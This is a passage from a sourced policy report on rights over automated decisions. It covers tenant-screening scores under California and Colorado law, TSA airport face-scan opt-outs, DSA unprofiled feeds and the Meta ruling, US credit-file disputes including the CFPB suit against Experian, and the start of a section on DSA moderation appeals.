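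California's rules cover her only if the landlord is large enough. This company is, but a family that owns twelve apartments almost certainly isn't. The software must also have made the decision without human involvement, as it does when it sends out the refusal automatically. If a leasing agent understands the score, reads the rest of her file and is free to accept her, the rules don't apply, and she gets no opt-out or appeal even if the agent follows the score. If the agent only clicks "confirm", the company fails this three-part test and the rules apply.

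If the refusal was automatic, the company had to show her a notice by the time it collected her information. If it chose to offer an opt-out, she could have asked for a leasing agent to decide, but the agent might have seen the same record of unpaid rent and refused her too. If it chose to offer an appeal instead, she could send the reviewer a bank statement proving she paid, but only after the refusal. The reviewer could overturn the decision, though another tenant may have signed the lease by then.

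She can also ask for the output and learn that she scored 52. Separately, she can use the privacy act to have the record of unpaid rent corrected. The correction would help with her next application to the company, but it would not by itself reopen this one.

Colorado's law applies to landlords of any size, so the family with twelve apartments would also have to comply if it used such a score. Under the October draft, if a leasing agent looked at the score and then refused the applicant, the law would presume that the score materially influenced the decision, though the company could try to prove otherwise.

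The teacher cannot opt out. She may see a link about automated decisions when she applies. After the refusal, the company has 30 days to explain what part the score played. If she asks for her data, it should include the false debt, and the October draft would also entitle her to the score. She can have the debt corrected, but she cannot demand that the company change her score from 52 to 68. To get the score reconsidered, she needs a human review. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and may not simply defer to the score. The company might reply that a review is not commercially reasonable because it has already let the apartment. Even if it accepts that the refusal was wrong, the Act does not expressly require it to offer her another apartment or pay for the extra weeks she spent in a hotel.

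Her rights can also depend on the reason for the refusal, because Colorado's Act excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. If the software had refused her because it flagged her payslip as forged, the company could argue that the Act gave her no right to an explanation or a review.

The example would change most in California if the landlord had bought the tenant report from an outside screening company, as many landlords do. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates such reports, and California's privacy act exempts much of the information that the federal law covers. A Californian refused housing over a purchased report may therefore have to rely on the federal law instead. Colorado's Act applies to various data sets that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). But a Denver landlord who bought the report cannot correct the screening company's files,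 so the teacher would have to dispute the false debt with that company.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

If the landlord in Colorado ignores the teacher's request, she cannot sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce these rights. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the company notice and 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little extra staff, the department is unlikely to pursue many individual refusals. The teacher can still sue under other laws, for example if she has evidence of discrimination.

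California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the state's privacy act. Individuals can sue under it only over certain data breaches, so a tenant can't sue under it over an automated decision.

A lawsuit may delay enforcement in Colorado. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general then asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case because the legislature might replace the law. The judge agreed. His order protects companies from investigation and penalties for alleged violations up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI was to request that injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting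 implementing rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

The order arose from a challenge to Colorado's old law, which the state has since replaced with a very different one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new Act will start on 1 January unless the case delays it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. If the order also protects companies that violate the new Act, people will have rights from January, but the only authority that can enforce them may not yet be able to investigate violations.

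From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how often it gave companies time to fix a violation. This duty expires at the start of 2030, after two reports, as does the 60-day period for fixing violations. The Act does not require anyone to count how many people ask for a human review or how many of them succeed, so Colorado's appeal and overturn rates will remain unknown unless the final rules add such a duty or deployers publish the figures themselves.

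## Opt-in and opt-out in use: airport face scans and profiled feeds

California's opt-out does not start until January 2027, but people can already refuse automation on the spot in two systems that millions use. At US airport checkpoints, travellers can decline to have a camera compare their face with their ID. In the EU, users of the largest online platforms can switch to a feed that is not based on a profile of them. Both systems use machine learning and usually run unless the person opts out.

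### How the airport check works

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens air passengers, began rolling out face-scanning machines at its checkpoints in 2023. By May 2025 it had more than 2,100 of them at over 250 airports and planned to expand to more than 430 airports, according to *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report by the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a US advocacy group.

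A traveller hands over her ID and a camera takes her picture. Software turns that picture and the photo on the ID into two sets of numbers, and reports a match if they are similar enough. This is one-to-one matching, which checks only whether she is the person pictured on the ID. If the software finds no match, she may have to try again or have an officer check her identity by hand.

TSA also runs PreCheck Touchless ID, a separate programme that PreCheck members can choose to join. It uses one-to-many matching, which compares the traveller's face with government-held photos of everyone due to fly from that airport that day. The chance of matching the traveller to somebody else rises with the number of photos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that TSA would expand the programme from 22 airports to 65 in the spring.

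A traveller who doesn't want the ordinary face scan has to tell the officer before the camera takes her picture. The officer then compares her face with her ID by eye. TSA's policy is that this takes no longer than the scan and that she keeps her place in the queue. According to *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026), travellers could still refuse at the end of November 2026, "almost certainly without any major repercussions".

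### What the signs say, and who reads them

Travellers are supposed to learn about the opt-out from signs at the cameras, which, according to TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology* page, inform everyone that taking part is voluntary. In a 2020 privacy assessment, the agency recognised that passengers might not realise it was photographing them, but considered the problem solved because they have to pose for the camera and there are signs nearby. But passengers who notice the camera may still not know that they can refuse. The wording of the signs can also be obscure. The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns* describes a complaint that they often refer to "biometric identity technology" instead of facial recognition.

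Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, issued a report on the programme in May 2025. The Board itself had too few members to act because President Trump had removed three in January. The report found the matching very accurate overall. In government tests, the software matched two different people less than once in 100,000 comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed*. But false matches were about five times as common for West African women aged 65 and over as for Central American males aged 12 to 20. The software also failed to recognise 21 of every 10,000 West African travellers, compared with an average of about 19.

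For most travellers, an error is unlikely and usually leads only to a manual check. The stronger reasons to refuse a scan concern privacy, such as what else the government might do with the images. The Board's staff recommended that face scans remain voluntary, and found weaknesses in how TSA informs travellers, obtains their consent and accounts for the programme.

The staff also found only 97 complaints mentioning face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, although TSA receives about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects. TSA's complaint form has no category for face recognition, so the low count is weak evidence that few people mind.

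### What the traveller survey found

AJL ran an online survey that received 864 responses between 2023 and June 2025. Its report focuses on 420 of them, which describe trips through 91 airports on or after 1 March 2024, the date from which TSA considered the system fully operational.

The sample is far from representative. AJL recruited respondents through its website, social media and newsletters while campaigning against the scans and telling people they could refuse. Of the 420 responses, 49 came from Boston, where AJL is based. People who already knew about the opt-out, or had an unpleasant experience, were probably much more likely to reply. The survey can show what happens to some travellers, but not how often it happens to travellers in general.

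Just over half of the respondents, 233 of 420, saw no sign about the right to opt out. Only four reported that an officer had asked for their consent. Of the 420 respondents, 411 gave a clear answer about whether they had asked to opt out:

| What happened | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Asked to opt out and succeeded | 195 |
| Asked and failed | 29 |
| Asked, but the result was unclear or not given | 13 |
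| Did not ask because they did not know they could | 83 |
| Did not ask because the camera scanned them first | 48 |
| Did not ask because they felt uncomfortable or feared consequences | 35 |
| Did not ask, with no such reason | 8 |

Of the 237 people who asked, 82 per cent succeeded. Like an overturn rate, that figure excludes everyone who never asked. If all 166 people who gave an obstacle as their reason for not asking had wanted to refuse, 195 of the 403 people who wanted to refuse, or 48 per cent, would have succeeded. Some of the 166 might have accepted the scan anyway, so the true figure for this sample is probably between 48 and 82 per cent.

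Some travellers refused the scan easily. One in Las Vegas told an officer that she thought the photo was optional, and the officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." But of the 192 people who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment. Across the whole sample, 23 said officers had told them something untrue, for example that the scan was mandatory, and 27 described extra manual screening after they opted out. One of those 27 said the delay contributed to a missed flight.

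### The bill to require opt-in

A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill in May 2025 that would change the default. Under the U.S. Senate's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025), TSA would check most travellers' documents without face recognition unless they gave express consent each time, and joining the queue would not count as consent. Members of PreCheck and similar schemes could opt out instead. TSA could not give anyone extra screening or worse conditions for refusing, and would have to announce the choice aloud as well as on signs.

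The Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider the bill on 30 July 2025 but dropped it from the agenda that day. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, said some members had questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025). Republican sources told Politico that TSA had worked against the bill behind the scenes, and one of the bill's sponsors, John Kennedy, said the same publicly. TSA gave no statement when Politico asked about this for its article *GOP privacy hawks wage quiet battle with TSA over face recognition bill* (2025).

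The agency's case therefore has to come mostly from its other statements. When TSA opposed a 2024 amendment that would have written the existing opt-out into law, a spokesperson said that face recognition "represents a significant security enhancement and improves traveler convenience", as quoted in *TSA fought proposal to require facial recognition opt-outs at airports*, an article on the website of Senator Jeff Merkley, another sponsor. TSA also maintains that it deletes images immediately, except in limited tests, and does not penalise or delay anyone who declines. If that is true, a law is arguably unnecessary, though obeying one would also require little change from TSA.

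Airlines and airports warned in a letter, reported in KSL's *US airlines oppose new limits on facial recognition at airport checkpoints*, that the bill could "increase wait times considerably". Trade groups estimated that TSA would have to redirect nearly three quarters of its budget to staff if it returned to manual checks. But the bill would let TSA scan everyone who agrees, so the cost depends on how many would agree. If passengers like the scans as much as TSA's spokesperson says, most would presumably agree. Asking each of them would still take a few seconds, which matters at a busy checkpoint.

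LegiScan's tracking page, *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025), lists the bill's referral to the committee in May 2025 as its last action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 other lawmakers revived a broader bill, which would stop federal agencies from using biometric systems without explicit permission from Congress.

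### The federal opt-out rule that disappeared

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, supported the airport opt-out with a general rule, Directive 026-11, which gave US citizens a right to decline face recognition for certain purposes other than law enforcement. The department removed the directive from its website in February 2025 and, as Buolamwini and colleagues note, did not say whether it still applied.

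The White House's Office of Management and Budget went further in March 2024 with memo M-24-10, which governed how federal agencies used AI. Agencies had to let people conveniently opt out of AI systems that affected their rights, in favour of a human alternative, where practicable. The opt-out had to be prominent and accessible. The memo exempted systems used only to deal with fraud, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations, and agencies could obtain a waiver if a human alternative would be less fair or impose undue hardship on the agency. The White House gave airport face scans as an example, saying that travellers could decline them without being delayed or losing their place in line.

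The Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises what stayed the same, including testing before use, impact assessments and human intervention. The new memo combines systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety into one "high-impact" category. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* lists the new memo's minimum requirements, which include "remedies or appeals" for people affected by AI-enabled decisions but no longer include an opt-out.

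An appeal is a poor replacement for the right to refuse a face scan at an airport checkpoint, because a successful complaint can't undo a scan that has already happened. That right now rests mainly on TSA's own policy, which the agency could change without a vote in Congress.

### A feed without profiling

EU law gives people a right to refuse profiled feeds. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems, the software that selects or ranks what people see. The DSA uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The first platforms had to comply in August 2023.

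A human checks travelers who refuse the airport face scan, but people who refuse a profiled feed just get different software. Instagram can sort posts from the accounts they follow by date, which is a fixed rule. TikTok can show videos that are popular in their region. Article 38 lets platforms keep the profiled feed as the default and does not require the alternative to be good.

Article 27 requires platforms that offer several ranking options to let users choose between them at any time, directly and easily, in the part of the interface where the ranked content appears. Article 25 prohibits designs that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free decisions.

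Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, relied on these rules when it sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2025. It complained that Instagram hid the unprofiled feed behind the logo on its home screen, and that people who found it lost direct access to functions such as private messages. Both apps also kept returning users to the profiled feed, so someone who opened Instagram fifteen times a day could have to opt out fifteen times.

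On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice direct and easy for Dutch users and to preserve it when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The court treated a choice that did not last as a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from what they want. The Dutch parliamentary election was less than four weeks away, and the court considered the matter urgent enough for an interim order. Meta had two weeks to comply or pay 100,000 euros a day, up to 5 million. That maximum was small for Meta, which was taking in more than 500 million dollars a day.

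Meta announced that it would appeal. It said it had already made substantial changes to comply with the DSA, and that the European Commission and EU regulators, not national courts, should handle such matters. The second point has some merit, since different courts could order different designs for the same app. But a user who has to wait for the Commission may spend years with a setting that resets itself.

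The DSA does not require platforms to publish how many people choose the unprofiled feed, so outsiders can't tell whether a redesign increases its use.

### How much defaults matter

Evidence from other fields suggests that the default makes a large difference. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to choose without a default, 79 per cent agreed. The result was similar for those who were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent of whom remained donors. Only 42 per cent agreed when they had to opt in, so in that experiment the opt-in missed many willing people.

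The same might not hold for face scans, where more people might refuse if asked. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found a substantial average effect, though it varied considerably between studies. Defaults tended to work better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

Small obstacles can also affect people's choices. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people different versions of the pop-ups that ask for consent to tracking. Removing the "reject" button from the first page, so that refusing took more clicks, raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, though the exact figure is uncertain with so few participants. Instagram's hidden option involved the same kind of obstacle.

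Figures on how many travellers opt out of airport face scans differ widely. In 2018 the airline Delta said that fewer than 2 per cent of passengers declined them at its international terminal in Atlanta. In AJL's survey, 58 per cent of those who gave a clear answer asked to opt out. Delta had a reason to report that its customers were content, and AJL mostly reached people interested in refusing, so neither figure measures how many travellers would refuse if they all understood the choice. Refusals under the Senate bill would be a better measure because, although the bill calls its rule an opt-in, officers would have to obtain express consent from each traveller, which in effect makes every traveller choose.

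### What a usable opt-out requires

People can refuse only if they get notice in time. A sign beside the camera comes late for someone who has already handed over their ID, and 48 of AJL's respondents said the camera had scanned them before they could object. The notice also has to be clear. Of the 187 who saw a sign about opting out, 90 said they had received no clear information about the programme. Asking travellers aloud would solve both problems better than a larger sign.

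She also needs an alternative that serves the same purpose. The manual ID check does, because it gets her through the same checkpoint to her flight. Feeds are harder to compare. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users in the United States to feeds in date order for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Some people may want an unprofiled feed so that they spend less time on the platform, but a platform that had to offer a good one could probably do better than date order.

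Travellers who refuse a face scan should not be penalised, even informally. TSA promises them equal treatment, but an officer who sighs, raises his voice or fetches another officer makes refusing harder for someone who is shy or whose flight leaves in twenty minutes. Travellers can't know beforehand how an officer will react. Rules against worse treatment therefore do little unless the agency trains its officers and has a way to find out when they break the rules. A complaint category for face recognition would be a simple first step.

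How long the choice should last depends on the system. An app can easily save someone's preference for an unprofiled feed, and Meta had no obvious technical reason to keep discarding it. At an airport, saving a refusal would mean keeping a list of people who refuse face scans. Many of them would hate to be on such a list, and some of AJL's respondents said officers had threatened to put them on one. For them, having to refuse on every trip may be less bad than being listed, provided refusing is quick.

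### When agreeing is not a free choice

Under an opt-in, nothing happens until the person agrees. This seems to avoid these difficulties, but she may agree only because the consequences of refusing are too severe. Under the GDPR, consent is not freely given if she has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment, and an imbalance of power between the two sides can also invalidate it.

In 2019, the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor because a school there had tested face recognition for taking attendance on 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held, among other things, that the consent was invalid because pupils depend on their school.

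A fee can have the same effect. In November 2023 Meta began requiring Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to either agree to personalised advertising or pay for a subscription, starting at 9.99 euros a month. The privacy group noyb cites figures suggesting that only 3 to 10 per cent of people want personalised advertising, but that more than 99 per cent consent when the alternative is a fee. If those figures are even roughly right, nearly everyone who consents does so to avoid the fee. The EDPB concluded in April 2024 that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only these two options, and a year later the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Meta argued that it has to fund the service somehow and that publishers commonly offer the same choice. That is a reason to let it charge or show advertising,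 but it could show advertising that relies on much less personal data.

TSA's Touchless ID is a less clear case. Members join voluntarily and get through the checkpoint faster, and a shorter wait is normally a legitimate reward. But if TSA moved officers from the ordinary lanes to the face-scanning ones, and people who refused then waited longer than they had before the programme existed, they would be penalised for refusing. The programme would still be opt-in, but a traveller with a connection to catch would have little choice.

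## Correcting the data: disputes over US credit files

American credit bureaus open files on people without asking for their consent, and people have no general way to opt out. They do have a right to get the file corrected. That right dates from the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, so there is far more evidence about how it works than about the newer rights in Colorado or the EU.

### From a false debt to a new score

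The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on about 200 million people. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other organisations supply the data, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). The bureaus match each record to a file by details such as name, address, birth date and Social Security number. Because the Social Security number is often missing or mistyped, the bureaus accept a record with a different number if the other details match well enough. A debt can therefore end up in a stranger's file. A statistical model built from data on earlier borrowers then turns the file into a score.

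Suppose a bus driver in Ohio applies for a $15,000 car loan on 2 March 2026. Her credit file contains an unpaid hospital bill that belongs to a woman with nearly the same name. The bill lowers her score to 631, and the lender's software rejects any applicant with a score below 660.

The lender must send the applicant a notice of her right to get a free copy of the credit report and dispute any errors in it, as the FTC told the Senate Commerce Committee. The notice arrives when she has a reason to check her file and shows her where to look.

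Suppose a woman finds a hospital bill she disputes on her credit file and writes to the credit bureau, enclosing a letter from the hospital. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the bureau to investigate free of charge. The bureau has five business days to notify the debt collector that supplied the record, and it must pass on all the relevant information she sent. It has 30 days to finish, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant material during that time. Until Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1996, the only time limit was "a reasonable period".

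The credit bureau then summarizes her dispute in a one-page form on a web platform called e-OSCAR. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, filed against Experian, describes the process. The form contains her personal details, the debt as her file currently shows it, and a three-digit code for the type of dispute. The credit bureau can add a short description and attach her documents. The collector replies with a two-digit code, telling the credit bureau to keep, change or delete the record. The two companies usually have no other contact about the case. Experian's staff can also correct a file themselves if someone's documents are conclusive, but they settle only a minority of disputes that way.

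The credit bureau must correct or delete the record if it finds the record inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify it. This rule helps the driver, because she wins the dispute if the collector never answers. Once the bureau decides, it has five business days to send her the result and a revised report. Without the hospital bill, her score would be 684, comfortably above the lender's threshold.

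### The refusal stays in place

If the driver's dispute reaches the credit bureau on 12 March, the bureau has until 10 April to finish its investigation and until 17 April to send the result. By then, more than six weeks will have passed since the refusal.

She can ask the bureau to tell the lender that it has deleted the bill. This right covers anyone she names who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if it was for employment. But nothing in the dispute procedure requires the lender to act on the notice. She has to apply again, which adds a "hard inquiry" to her file, a record that often affects the score.

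Meanwhile she needed a car to get to work, so she borrowed the 15,000 dollars from a dealer at 14 per cent over five years. The lender that refused her would have charged 8 per cent. She pays 349 dollars a month instead of 304, a difference of about 2,700 dollars over the loan. She may be able to refinance once her file is correct, but she won't get back the extra interest she has paid. Suing the credit bureau would be difficult, because the FCRA requires it to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and a bureau can do that and still make mistakes.

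Reviving the old application automatically could be a mistake, because the driver's income may have changed or the lender may have tightened its rules. But when the lender receives the notice of deletion, it could rerun its software on the corrected file and tell her whether she would now qualify. That would take very little effort and spare her from guessing.

The other two bureaus may also have the false bill on file. If the collector realises that the bill isn't the driver's, it must correct what it told them as well. If the first bureau deleted the bill only because the collector missed the deadline, nobody has established that the bill was wrong, and the driver may have to file two more disputes, one with each of the other bureaus.

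### What the error studies found

The FTC published the main study of errors in credit files in 2012. It covered 1,001 randomly selected people. Pilot studies had shown that people with low scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors, so the researchers sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. A research associate went through each person's three credit reports with them by phone. If the person disputed something that could affect their score, the associate prepared a letter for them to sign and send. The bureaus could not tell from the letters who was in the study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained new reports, and FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, calculated how any changes affected the person's scores.

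| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an error that could affect the score | 262 | 26% |
| Got at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

Nine people's scores fell, and for more than half of the 129 people the largest change was under 20 points. But even a small change can alter a decision when someone is close to a threshold. If the sample was representative, about 10 million people (5 per cent of 200 million) had an error that might have worsened the terms of a loan.

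Of the 262 people who disputed something, 79 per cent got a change, though 109 got only some of the changes they had asked for. These people had much more help than usual, because an associate had gone through the reports with them and drafted the letters. The bus driver would have to do both alone. The FTC also counted an error as confirmed whenever a bureau changed the record. Bureaus must delete what they can't verify, so some of the changed records may have been accurate. Some records that stayed in the files may also have been false.

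For the 2015 follow-up, researchers interviewed 121 of the 179 people who still had a disputed item in their files. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, but 84 still believed that something was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to drop the dispute. Their most common reason was that the error was unimportant or that they weren't interested in pursuing it, followed by lack of time. Forty-nine of the 121 said the bureau had never told them that the item would stay. Some had probably forgotten letters sent about a year earlier, but the FTC thought the problem serious enough to recommend better notices.

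The follow-up also checked whether deleted information had come back. It had for 2 of the 202 people whose reports the researchers obtained again.

These results describe an older dispute process. By the end of 2013, the bureaus had begun letting people upload documents online, and a new version of e-OSCAR required lenders to look at them.

### Complaints in 2025

The CFPB received 5.8 million complaints about credit or consumer reporting in 2025, 5.1 million of them about the three national bureaus, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2019 it received just over 150,000, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

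Companies closed 40 per cent of the 2025 complaints with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a file, and 51 per cent with only an explanation. They paid money in 0.02 per cent of cases. These figures do not show how many files contain errors, because one person can complain about four companies in a single submission and do so again a month later. A company may also have granted relief because it could not verify a record, not because the record was false.

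It is unclear how many of these complaints followed an earlier dispute with the bureau. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90 per cent of the people complaining said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. Experian's records matched this, but Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 per cent. It seems unlikely that Experian's complainants were so much more diligent than the others, so the bureaus probably record disputes differently. The report also identifies nearly identical replies that the bureaus had each used more than 1,000 times. In mid-2025 all three were taking over 50 days on average to answer, close to the 60-day limit.

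### The lawsuit against Experian

The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before the change of president. Experian handles over a million disputes a month, and the CFPB accused it of conducting "sham investigations" of them.

Several of the allegations concern the codes. Experian's website offered no option for a debt settled for less than the full amount, so people had to choose "Account paid in full", which Experian translated into a code for a dispute about the account's status. It also used a code meaning that the person had given no specific reason when they had given one, and sometimes failed to forward their documents. A lender could therefore respond correctly to the code without considering the actual complaint.

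The CFPB also alleges that Experian accepted replies that could not be true, such as an overdue amount larger than the total debt or a first missed payment a month after the borrower had paid off the loan. Experian could have checked bankruptcy records or asked the lender, but the CFPB says it routinely did neither. It allegedly forwarded more than 2 million disputes late between January 2018 and October 2021. In some letters, it told people that an item "was either updated or deleted" without saying which.

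Another allegation is that deleted debts can return under a different company's name. If the collector in the driver's case sold the hospital bill to another company, that company could report it again. According to the CFPB, Experian's safeguards only stop the company that originally supplied a record from putting it back. The FTC's follow-up suggests that such returns were rare a decade earlier, but the FTC checked only about 200 people after one year, and a collector may sell a debt later than that.

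American Banker's *CFPB sues Experian for mishandling credit report errors* reports that Experian called the lawsuit "without merit" and contrary to long-standing legal precedent. The company said it had been working constructively with the CFPB and that the agency had sued without any communication.

In May 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the CFPB's allegations about how Experian took in and forwarded disputes were sufficient, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025). She also found some claims too old, unless Experian had agreed to extend the time limit. The CFPB then produced an agreement, but it was with a different Experian company, so in August she dismissed those claims again and let the CFPB amend them. In October she refused to dismiss the third version. In January 2026 she struck out Experian's defence that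 the CFPB had waited too long to sue, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026).

According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the two sides were still gathering evidence at that point, and the court had not ruled on whether the allegations were true. The CFPB has dropped six other credit reporting cases but kept this one, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), so the agency's new leadership apparently thinks the case has some merit.

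### Mass disputes and automatic answers

The bureaus make a serious argument that many disputes are not genuine. Credit repair firms charge people to improve their credit files, and the rule on unverifiable records gives them a reason to dispute accurate debts too. Suppose a firm disputes 1,000 accurate debts and the lenders fail to answer in 3 per cent of cases. The bureaus must then delete 30 accurate records, which the firm can show its customers as results. Sending another thousand letters costs the firm almost nothing, but each one starts a new 30-day deadline for a bureau. Having staff study every file would be very expensive, so a bureau will naturally want to turn letters into codes and accept the lender's answer.

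The CFPB now largely agrees with the bureaus about complaints. In its annual report, it says that AI tools let people "flood the system with duplicative and spurious submissions", and that this makes genuine complaints harder to deal with. Accurate records also have some value to other borrowers, because if bureaus deleted many true debts, lenders could rely less on credit files and might charge careful borrowers more.

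In February 2026 the CFPB began telling people to dispute errors with the credit bureaus before complaining to it. It later added two-factor authentication and planned to check addresses. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) reports that the CFPB developed the reforms with companies including the three credit bureaus. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that a staffing proposal would cut the CFPB's complaints team by 40 per cent from its size in early 2025.

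Consumer advocates think these measures will deter people with real errors. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that the notices make people agree to "onerous and legally dubious statements" before they can ask for help, even help with a mortgage. In NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, its director of consumer reporting, Chi Chi Wu, accuses the CFPB of "throwing new obstacles in their path". In a 2009 report, Wu had already criticised the automated handling of disputes, so the recent flood of complaints can't have led the bureaus to automate, although it gives them a reason to continue.

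Nobody knows how many of the disputes are spurious. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but one national bureau returned more than 90 per cent of them. Either that bureau receives nearly all the fraudulent complaints or it suspects fraud much more readily than the others do.

Poor investigations can also add to the volume of disputes. If the bus driver's hospital letter never reaches the collector, she will probably dispute the bill again, and her second letter will look like one of the repeated disputes that credit repair firms send. The FCRA lets a bureau drop a dispute that it reasonably considers "frivolous or irrelevant", if it gives its reasons within five business days. But a filter for repeated wording would also catch honest people who copied the sample letter on the FTC's website. Checking a random sample of disputes by hand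 would show how many are genuine and how often the coded exchange leads to the wrong result.

### What correction cannot reach

The FCRA lets people dispute an "item of information" in their file. A person whose file is accurate has no false item to dispute, even if it led to a wrong prediction that they would not repay a loan. Colorado's law expressly excludes scores and predictions from correction, but in the EU the SCHUFA ruling allows people to contest some scores as decisions.

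Opinions are hard to correct for a similar reason. If a former landlord unfairly describes a tenant as difficult, the tenant can't disprove it with a bank statement. She would need someone to weigh her account against the landlord's.

Accurate information can also give the wrong impression. Suppose a man missed three payments while he was in hospital and has paid on time ever since. The record of missed payments is accurate, so the bureau will keep it. If he disputes it as incomplete and the investigation doesn't resolve the matter, he can add a short statement to his file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps him write it, and must normally include the statement or a summary in later reports. But the statement won't affect a score calculated only from dates and amounts, and the dispute procedure doesn't require the lender to have anyone read it.

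A credit score can be miscalculated even when the file behind it is accurate, and checking the file won't reveal the error. *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports that Equifax sent out incorrect scores for three weeks in 2022 because of a coding fault. Equifax denies wrongdoing but has agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action on behalf of about 4 million people, according to *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (KIRO 7, 2026). *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement* (Hurley, 2026) reports that people had four weeks left to claim at the end of November 2026. Divided equally, the money would come to $25 each before legal costs, enough to cover about two weeks of the extra interest on the bus driver's car loan.

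## Appeals against content moderation under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has required very large platforms to handle complaints about removed posts since August 2023. The largest social media platforms in the EU together receive more than five million such complaints a month and typically answer them within hours. By comparison, American credit bureaus have 30 days to answer a dispute. The DSA also requires very large platforms to publish the results of complaints, so outsiders can estimate both an appeal rate and an overturn rate.

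### From an automated removal to a court

Suppose a midwife in Lyon posts a video on Instagram at nine on Monday morning to advertise a breastfeeding class on Wednesday evening. A machine-learning model classifies the video as nudity, and Instagram removes it within a minute, without any employee looking at it. The DSA allows this, but platforms must be open about their use of automation, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (Virkkunen, 2025), a reply to a member of the European Parliament.

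If Instagram removes a midwife's video, Article 17 requires it to send her a statement of reasons. The statement must give the rule she supposedly broke, the facts behind the decision and the ways to challenge it, and say whether Instagram used software to find the video or to decide to remove it. The duty also covers milder measures, such as showing a post to fewer people or stopping its author from earning money with it. Platforms don't have to send a statement for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, which is mostly spam.

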